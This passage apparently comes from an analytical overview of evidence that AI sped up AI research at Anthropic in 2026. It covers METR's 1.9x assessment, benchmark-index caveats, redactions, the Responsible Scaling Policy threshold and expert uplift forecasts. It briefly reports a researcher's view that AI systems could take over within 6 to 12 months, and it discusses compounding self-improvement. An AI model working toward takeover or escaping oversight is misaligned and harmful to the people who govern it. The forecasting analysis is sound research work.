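Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, using internal benchmarks as well as public ones. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far above the trend of its earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Mythos represented about six months of progress, though it came two months after Opus 4.6. But outsiders estimated that Mythos would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, which was on trend. Marcus cited this estimate as a reason not to panic about the model.

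Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and work by agents, while the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. But as a reader pointed out, the estimate of 161 came from Naam, who had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale. Both results rested on the same data, so a different mix of benchmarks can't explain the gap between them.

The more likely explanation is that the two charts compare Mythos with different models. Anthropic compared it with earlier Claude models, while Naam compared it with the best models from any company. Suppose the best score from any company rises steadily by 14 points a year, and Anthropic is 4 points behind in February but catches up by April. Anthropic's own best score then rises by 6.3 points in two months, 2.7 times as fast as the leading score, which has not sped up.

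Revenue can give a similar false impression. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x. As Anthropic's share increases, combined growth speeds up even if each company keeps growing at the same rate. Anthropic's own growth did speed up in early 2026, but Todd doubts this could last.

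AI could have helped Anthropic catch up, but there is fairly good evidence that it was not the main cause of the jump. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It kept the details confidential, so outsiders can't check this.

Todd reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the jump, which was six months of progress in two, or a threefold speedup. In February, Anthropic's researchers reported a median productivity gain of 2x with Opus 4.6. Even if they were right, that gain would make overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula from the previous section. Todd thinks the jump was more likely due to chance, catching up or an unusually large increase in training compute than to AI speeding up research. Mythos cost about five times as much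 to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large.

If Mythos was a one-off gain from a larger model, Anthropic's smaller models should have stayed on the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, stayed on it. The estimated acceleration also depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Progress became 1.9 times as fast with the break at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast with the break at Opus 4.6. Because the estimate varies so much, it mostly reflects how far one model was above the trend line.

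Before METR tested Mythos, Todd suggested that an 80% time horizon of about six hours would support Anthropic's index. Naam has since given METR's result as about three hours in one article and four in another. Both figures are below six, but Opus 4.6's horizon was only about one hour, and the usual trend would have raised this to 1.4 hours by April. Mythos therefore seems to have been a large improvement at METR's tasks, though Opus 4.6 may have been slightly below trend at 80% success.

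### More automation at the same pace

Naam argues that the amount of research AI does has risen much more than the pace of progress. Between February and August 2026, Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research, by the company's own measure, while the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at roughly its usual rate. He also points to the slow growth in the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably.

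Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but attributes much of the speedup to catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who say that faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the rest, but don't settle how much AI contributed.

This is a good argument against a large speedup across the industry, but a weak one against a small speedup. Even if AI makes that quarter of the work ten times as fast, researchers' work as a whole becomes only about 1.3 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would then be only 1.1 times as fast, so the index would rise by about 15 points a year instead of 14, a difference too small to detect from a few months of scores.

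AI's contribution could also be growing even if the trend is steady. If the easy gains from reinforcement learning are running out, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted, progress should have slowed in 2026 without some new source of improvement. That source could be AI's help, larger budgets or new ideas from people, and the trend alone is not enough to tell which.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency would help more in principle. They measure how quickly the computing power needed for a given score falls, so a sudden speed-up would at least rule out larger training runs as the explanation. But the two estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite are too far apart to show whether anything changed in 2026.

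Another reply to Naam is that public models lag behind the ones companies use internally. thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting acceleration, but argues that this explanation fails once the chart includes the company's unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew the chart found that it fits a jump at Mythos combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

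If every model reaches the public three months late, the public trend has the same slope as the internal one, and only the last three months of progress are hidden. An acceleration inside companies in late 2025 should therefore have appeared in public models during 2026. It could stay hidden for longer if the delay is growing, for example because companies spend more time testing dangerous models before release. A speedup could also be too recent or too small to see, or limited to one company that started behind the others.

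## METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything would stop the speedup from continuing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic probably improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

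METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising in principle. Research has diminishing returns, and progress depends on growth in computing power, so doubling the pace would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input.

### What METR could see

thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data. Besides the surveys, code counts and agent spending mentioned earlier, METR had:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
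- historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods;
- the computing power used for training in many areas;
- headcount, and which staff were behind which advances;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out particularly sensitive topics.

The unreleased models were especially useful because they show progress the public can't yet see. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

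*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to these models, so METR relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed. Anthropic also withheld a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data for METR, doing analysis and giving feedback. They probably understood the data better than any outsider could, but their help made the assessment less independent than a full audit would be.

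### How METR gets 1.9x

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls the AECI. The calculation has three steps:

1. Anthropic tests each model on a set of benchmarks, some of them internal, and combines the results into one score.
2. METR puts the scores on a timeline. An unreleased model has no launch date, so its date is the day most Anthropic employees could start using it.
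3. METR compares how fast the scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before.

The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. At that rate, 29 points would have taken 1.9 years. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's version of this comparison, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

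Doubling the points gained each year much more than doubles the change in what models can do. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If that also holds for Anthropic's index, a gain of 15 points makes the tasks a model can complete 8 times as long, and a gain of 29 points makes them about 56 times as long.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to include. The scores can also become noisier over time. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting quotes Anthropic saying it used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches. If each evaluation has a similar, independent error, the random error in the score is about 1.5 times as large for Opus 4.8 as for earlier launches.

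### Why other analyses give 1.1x to 2.9x

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Different assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4x |
| dprkay's trend lines with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview | 1.63x to 1.69x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

The range from 1.1x to 2.9x comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. For example, suppose one model solves 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and the next solves 90. The new model is slightly more capable if the ten extra tasks are only slightly harder than the first 80, but far more capable if they are far harder. The two scores don't show how much harder the extra tasks are, so the index needs an assumption about it.

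This probably affects recent models most. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, notes that most benchmarks are too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster without changing the earlier trend much. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data can't rule out a very small acceleration.

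METR's estimate falls from 1.9x to 1.4x when it includes models from other companies, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The likely reason is that Anthropic has been catching up with its competitors. The 1.9x estimate better measures how Anthropic's pace has changed, but some of that change may come from adopting methods that other companies already had. The 1.4x estimate is less affected by this.

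Mythos could also have been a large jump followed by a smaller acceleration, as in dprkay's redrawn chart. The new slope is 1.63 times the old one if the faster trend starts with Mythos, and 1.69 times if it starts ten weeks later, which allows time for a new model to affect research. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

METR's overall judgement differs slightly from the benchmark result because METR also considered the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project thought 2x was likely, but they disagreed with one another and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks.

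### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR first considered computing power, the most obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic uses more compute to train its models every year, but this can't explain an acceleration unless compute has started growing faster. If training compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it would add roughly the same number of points to the index each year. METR had Anthropic's training records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

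Readers can't check this claim, but it is probably the most reliable part of the attribution because it is about numbers that METR saw. It could still be true if one model was unusually large, as Mythos seems to have been, as long as growth over the whole period was steady.

The remaining explanations are harder to separate. The full version of the assessment estimated how much computing power, data and better algorithms each contributed. But even if better algorithms explain the whole acceleration, those algorithms could have come from AI help, from more or better researchers, or from a new line of research that happened to work.

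METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a subjective judgement based on mixed evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But of the 11 researchers quoted in the public version, two mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

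As with computing power, hiring can explain the acceleration only if it has also sped up. METR had the headcount data to test this, but those data are not public.

METR also considers the interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This is weak support, because the answers are so hard to interpret that they could also fit a much smaller effect.

The 80% refers to October 2026, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. For the pace to have been a constant 1.9x since October 2025, those other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. It seems more likely that the pace rose during the year, as dprkay suggests. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months.

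We can use the 80% figure to estimate AI's contribution. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase from 1x to 1.9x, other causes account for 0.18, and Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times its old pace without the extra AI help. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). Other assumptions give a wide range of results.

| Total acceleration | AI's effect if it accounts for 50% | AI's effect if it accounts for 80% |
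|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.1x |

Staff already had some AI help in the baseline period, so the progress multiplier would be somewhat higher relative to no AI at all.

The 1.6x effect is on overall progress, so it can't be compared directly with the 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff report for their own work. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.2x to speed up overall progress by 1.6x. An uplift of 12x would speed it up by about 3x, which is at the top of METR's range even if AI caused the whole acceleration.

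### A rival explanation

OpenAI's progress sped up in a similar way a year earlier, before agents could have been the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that the faster industry trend since 2024 came mostly from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's best score began rising roughly twice as fast when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their trend roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in public scores.

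Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning shouldn't also explain the change at Anthropic, where it would have arrived a year later.

This explanation has a lot in its favour. It would account for the lower estimate when METR includes other companies' models, and for the lack of a second acceleration in the best score from any company. It also agrees with METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR lists reasons Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a slow baseline makes a return to normal look like an acceleration. If a fairer baseline were 20 points a year instead of 15, for example, growth of 29 points a year would be a 1.45x acceleration.

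However, a late change of training method would most naturally cause a single increase in pace, and would not explain why some growth rates kept increasing in 2026. METR could also look for this effect directly in historical data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But the analysis that would show how METR ruled out a larger role for the new method isn't public.

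If reinforcement learning was the main cause of the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should continue at the new rate or slow down as the easy gains run out. If AI help is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve, unless something else holds it back.

### Assistance and autonomy

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. A researcher still decides what to test, and an agent writes code that would have taken her a day. METR understands that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But researchers described significant "signs of life" that suggest this could happen soon. The current lack of full autonomy fits Anthropic's own automation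 index, which put none of the company's work at the fully autonomous level in August.

While people direct the work, their time and judgement limit how many agents they can use well, and so how much further research could speed up. Autonomous research would remove that limit, though the agents would still need computing power for their experiments.

METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments. It was not confident in this result because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how close any of them might be. The lack of a bottleneck also doesn't show that progress will accelerate, only that it could continue.

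### Redactions and checkable tasks

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted information. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

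McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that helping other companies go faster would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a plausible reason to hide the details of a training method, but a weaker one for hiding evidence about hiring or past growth rates. Outsiders don't know how much of the redacted material is evidence of this sort.

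It is unclear whether the redacted evidence supports a higher or a lower estimate. thezvi reads METR as implying that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. The evidence also includes at least one explanation unrelated to AI.

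Even unredacted, the index would cover only a limited kind of work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that software or a language model can grade. Naam goes further and argues that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in real research, by a growing margin.

METR replies that the index has sometimes understated growth in the effects of AI on real work. Both claims could be true, but of different kinds of work. A model that is better at optimising code could save an Anthropic engineer a lot of time without being any better at judging ideas. The evidence for "twice as fast" is much stronger for coding than for research as a whole.

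### Anthropic's changing statements

Anthropic's own account of its acceleration has changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | Progress sped up, but because of human research |
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the risk report | Central estimate just below 2; could plausibly be above |
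| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
| Later in the autumn | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| November | Filing for its share sale | "May imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |

According to Infobae, METR's figure is 1.9x rather than 1.7x because METR used the same index but added newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The two August versions are harder to reconcile. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was an accurate summary of its best guess. But that wording left out the possibility that the true figure was already above 2. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

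The larger change is from the spring, when Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the 4x productivity gain its staff reported. By that standard, even the 12x gain they reported in October would fall far short of doubling progress. Either Anthropic has changed its view of how much staff productivity gains speed up research, or it thinks much of the acceleration has other causes.

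### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties its safety measures to the capabilities of its models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches the threshold for dramatic acceleration when two conditions hold:

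1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but writes that the opinion is her own. She took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

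METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, is more cautious. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The disagreement depends partly on how to read the first condition. METR's estimate of 1.9x is slightly below 2x, but the interval includes 2x, and most METR staff think the true figure is around 2x. The condition is also met if Anthropic only expects such an acceleration. If progress is at 1.9x and still speeding up, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic expects it to stay below 2x.

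Two other parts of the policy's wording help Anthropic. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, but METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had a faster stretch that counts as sustained, the ratio would be below 1.9. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

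The second condition is easier to meet because it requires only that AI is a plausible cause. METR's 80% estimate is a weak measurement, but it is enough to show that AI is plausible as a cause. Anthropic would fail this condition only if nostalgebraist's explanation were very likely.

Cotra's reading seems slightly stronger, mainly because the policy counts expected acceleration and a plausible link to AI is enough. But a careful reader of the same evidence could conclude that Anthropic is just short of the threshold. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against the policy.

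Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce the next gain sooner. Whether it does depends on the returns to research and the bottlenecks that METR was unsure about. A doubling of pace at one company is compatible with such compounding, but also with a one-time shift to a faster steady rate.

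thezvi found the result unsurprising, but called the situation grim and thinks time is running out. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if they were the price of getting the report. He supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should ask for the full assessment.

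## Expert estimates of the current speedup

In spring 2026, the most detailed estimates from forecasters and researchers put AI's effect on the overall pace of AI progress at only about 1.2x. METR's assessment of Anthropic then pointed to a larger effect, and some of the forecasters have since changed their minds.

### How the question changes the answer

A progress multiplier is how many times faster AI is improving than it would without AI help. Experts can estimate it directly, but they usually estimate how much AI helps the staff, then convert that into an effect on progress.

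Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (Redwood Research, 2026) recommends asking people what increase in their working speed would be as valuable to them as their AI tools. If an engineer values AI as much as working 1.6 times as fast without it, her uplift is 1.6x. This wording excludes low-value tasks that she does only because AI makes them easy. His later Redwood Research post on Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes this from asking how many times larger the company would have to be to make up for losing AI. Multiplying staff helps less than multiplying everyone's speed by the same factor, so people should give higher answers to the question about size.

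The same expert can therefore give very different numbers without changing his mind. The table shows Greenblatt's views in April 2026. The last two rows are calculated from his 1.55x estimate, using his formula for converting labour into progress.

| What AI speeds up | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The work people now do, compared with doing the same work without AI | 3x to 20x |
| Research engineering | 1.75x |
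| All research labour | 1.55x |
| Progress in algorithms | 1.27x |
| All AI progress, including larger training runs | 1.18x |

The estimates also depend on the baseline. Greenblatt compares today's staff with staff who have no AI, or only AI from 2020, whereas METR's baseline for Anthropic already includes some AI help.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Toner and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop of researchers, policy experts and forecasters, some from leading AI companies. They call the exact gains from AI-written code "not yet clear", partly because METR's first trial had just found a slowdown. One successful machine learning researcher said AI could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used AI to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. These examples show large gains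 on tasks that suit AI, but they don't show how much AI sped up research overall.

Their report mentions a 20% productivity boost, but only to illustrate how a small gain might grow. The participants disagreed about whether it would. Some expected AI to take over more and more of the research, with each improvement speeding up the next. Others expected progress to level off, either because further improvements would need too much computing power or because AI would remain unable to do some of the work. People might also keep finding new kinds of work that only they could do. A 20% boost today would be consistent with any of these views.

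In Redwood Research's discussion with readers, Greenblatt estimated the uplift for research labour at about 1.3x with Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.55x with Mythos Preview. He based these estimates on surveys, conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of AI. He thought well-informed Anthropic staff would put their uplift closer to 1.5x than to the 4x in the company's poll.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated a coding uplift of 2x in the group's update for the second quarter of 2026. He treated 1.04x, the result for new developers in METR's repeat trial, as roughly a lower bound. He also considered Anthropic's staff poll and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for research labour.

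| Expert | Date | Quantity | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Early April 2026 | All AI progress | 1.15x to 1.2x | Own use of AI, talks with Anthropic staff |
| Todd | Spring 2026 | All AI progress | About 1.2x | Greenblatt's estimate for labour |
| Greenblatt | Mid-2026 | Research labour | 1.7x | Private estimate that Kokotajlo cites |
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2026 | Coding | 2x | METR's repeat trial, Anthropic's poll, Greenblatt |
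| Kwa | July 2026 | Researcher uplift | About 2.5x | Code output at Anthropic |
| METR | October 2026 | Pace of Anthropic's progress, from all causes | About 2x | Anthropic's records and interviews |

### The AI Futures method

The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that comes from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that it doubles every five months:

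uplift after *t* months = 1 + (uplift today − 1) × 2^(*t*/5)

Starting from 2x, coding uplift would reach 3x after five months, 5x after ten and about 6.3x after a year. It would reach 20x, Kokotajlo's estimate for an Automated Coder, after about 21 months.

| Coding uplift today | After one year | Time to reach 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 1.2x | 44 months |
| 1.5x | 3.6x | 26 months |
| 2x | 6.3x | 21 months |
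| 4x | 16.8x | 13 months |

An error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the starting value. Halving the starting value of uplift minus 1 would delay every later milestone by only five months. If uplift minus 1 doubled every 3.5 months, coding uplift would go from 2x to nearly 12x in a year.

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Kokotajlo starts from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. He lengthens this to about 3.5 months because Mythos was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and then to five months partly because his colleague Eli Lifland and Greenblatt think growth is slower.

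Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was getting worse. This is right if people always report twice the true benefit (uplift minus 1). The true figures would then be 1.125x and 2.5x, and the benefit would still have grown twelvefold. But developers in METR's first trial overestimated their whole speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the 1.25x was a slowdown to 0.83x, and no doubling time can be calculated from it. The two surveys also differ in that the 1.25x is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later poll.

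Greenblatt estimated that the uplift for engineering rose from 1.4x at the start of 2026 to 1.6x three months later, which implies a doubling time close to five months. This doesn't independently support Kokotajlo's estimate, because Kokotajlo took Greenblatt's opinion into account.

The group's full model uses coding uplift differently. It adds the work of people and AI agents together to get a total amount of coding labour, then estimates how that labour, computing power and skill at choosing experiments affect the growth of AI capabilities. Greenblatt describes his own formula as basically a simplified version of this model with somewhat different numbers, so it can show roughly how the conversion works:

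1. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a coding uplift of 2x gives a researcher uplift of about 1.41x under Cobb-Douglas.
2. With computing power fixed, progress in algorithms becomes 1.41^0.55, or about 1.21 times as fast.
3. If algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress, overall progress becomes about 1.14 times as fast.

A year of growth at Kokotajlo's rate would bring the coding uplift to 6.3x, but this would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Coding could therefore speed up several-fold before the effect became obvious in public test scores. The overall speedup would be higher if AI also helped with other research work, as it increasingly does.

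A reader of the update objected that a large speedup doesn't show that AI can replace programmers. If an AI makes people 20 times as fast but can't finish anything without them, a company that fires its programmers will get no work done. This is a good objection to using 20x as the threshold for an Automated Coder, but it doesn't affect the estimate of today's uplift.

### The case for a small effect

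Todd argued in spring 2026 that the effect was small. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks about half the time and one-hour tasks about 80% of the time, but these tasks were much better specified than most research. He thought this would let researchers automate less than half of their work. Even if the automated work took no time, they would be less than twice as fast. He estimated that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast, based on Greenblatt's figure of about 1.6x for labour and an allowance for limited computing power. He reports that the AI Futures team gave him a similar figure for labour.

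Todd acknowledges that researchers could gain more by switching to projects that need a lot of basic engineering. His argument also depends on what models could do in February. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had improved a lot by October, so his argument is a weak guide to the speedup in autumn.

Others, such as Naam, accept that progress has sped up but doubt that AI's help is the main reason. In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. These arguments don't rule out a 1.2x multiplier, which would be hard to see in the trends.

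### Revisions after METR's assessment

In METR's central estimate, AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which implies that it made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Kokotajlo's figures suggested a much smaller speedup. Even if coding uplift had grown from 2x to 3x by October, the conversion above would give an overall multiplier of only about 1.2x.

According to the blogger Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that the assessment changed the minds of some experts who had thought AI-driven acceleration was further off.

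Most published revisions concern when AI will reach future milestones, so they don't give a new figure for the current multiplier. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have moved their dates earlier. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause in development. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, now extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

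Zvi made only minor changes, because he thought the companies' earlier statements already pointed to rapid acceleration. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate, and worries that some people are overreacting. According to NDTV, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agrees that AI has made the company's research faster but finds it hard to say by how much.

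*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that METR's 2x understates how much AI speeds up the research itself, because doubling overall progress takes much more than twice as much research work. The argument is correct if AI caused nearly all of the acceleration, as Linch believes, but METR's estimate of AI's share is lower and very uncertain.

The same reasoning can also support a lower estimate. By Greenblatt's formula, AI could make overall progress 1.6 times as fast only if researcher uplift were about 3.2x. If uplift is still close to 1.7x, either AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks or the formula is wrong. The public evidence isn't good enough to choose between these explanations.

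### How earlier estimates have held up

Nobody has measured the true speedup, so earlier estimates can only be compared with later, better-informed ones. The AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in 2025, when its AI 2027 scenario begins. The lower estimate is consistent with METR's first trial, which found that AI tools slowed developers down.

In 2026, forecasters more often underestimated the pace of improvement. Greenblatt had expected progress to be a bit slower than in 2025, but he revised his forecast to considerably faster progress in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts from 14 January already seemed much too conservative a month later. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029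 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. These forecasts are about what AI can do, which someone could underestimate while overestimating how much AI speeds up research.

Greenblatt's range of 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026 was probably too low for Anthropic by October, but the evidence doesn't clearly rule it out. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that, its effect would be about 1.2x, which is within his range. He may also have meant an average over the year. If the multiplier rose steadily from 1.15x in January to 1.6x in October, it would have averaged just under 1.4x.

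### Shared evidence

The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on one another and on the same few figures from Anthropic. Todd uses Greenblatt's estimate, and Kokotajlo uses both Greenblatt's estimate and Anthropic's poll. Linch starts from METR's result. Greenblatt helped Cotra with modelling for her post on METR's assessment, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave her comments.

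Averaging such estimates removes little of the error. If five experts made equally large, independent errors, their average would typically be off by 55% less than one expert's estimate. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it would be off by only 8% less. Errors could become correlated if, for example, an exaggerated staff poll raised several estimates at once. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence.

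Greenblatt suggests that an outside group survey employees, managers and company leaders, using precise definitions of uplift. He would rather hear from people who have thought carefully about the question than from a representative sample. Choosing respondents this way should reduce confusion about definitions, though people who think a lot about AI forecasting may share other biases.

The estimates also focus on Anthropic, which makes them a poor guide to the whole industry. In April, Greenblatt guessed that AI was speeding up engineering most at Anthropic, less at OpenAI, and much less at Google DeepMind. He was unsure about the ranking, partly because Google DeepMind's staff might be using Anthropic's models. Inspecting OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as METR inspected Anthropic, would probably improve these estimates more than polling other experts would.
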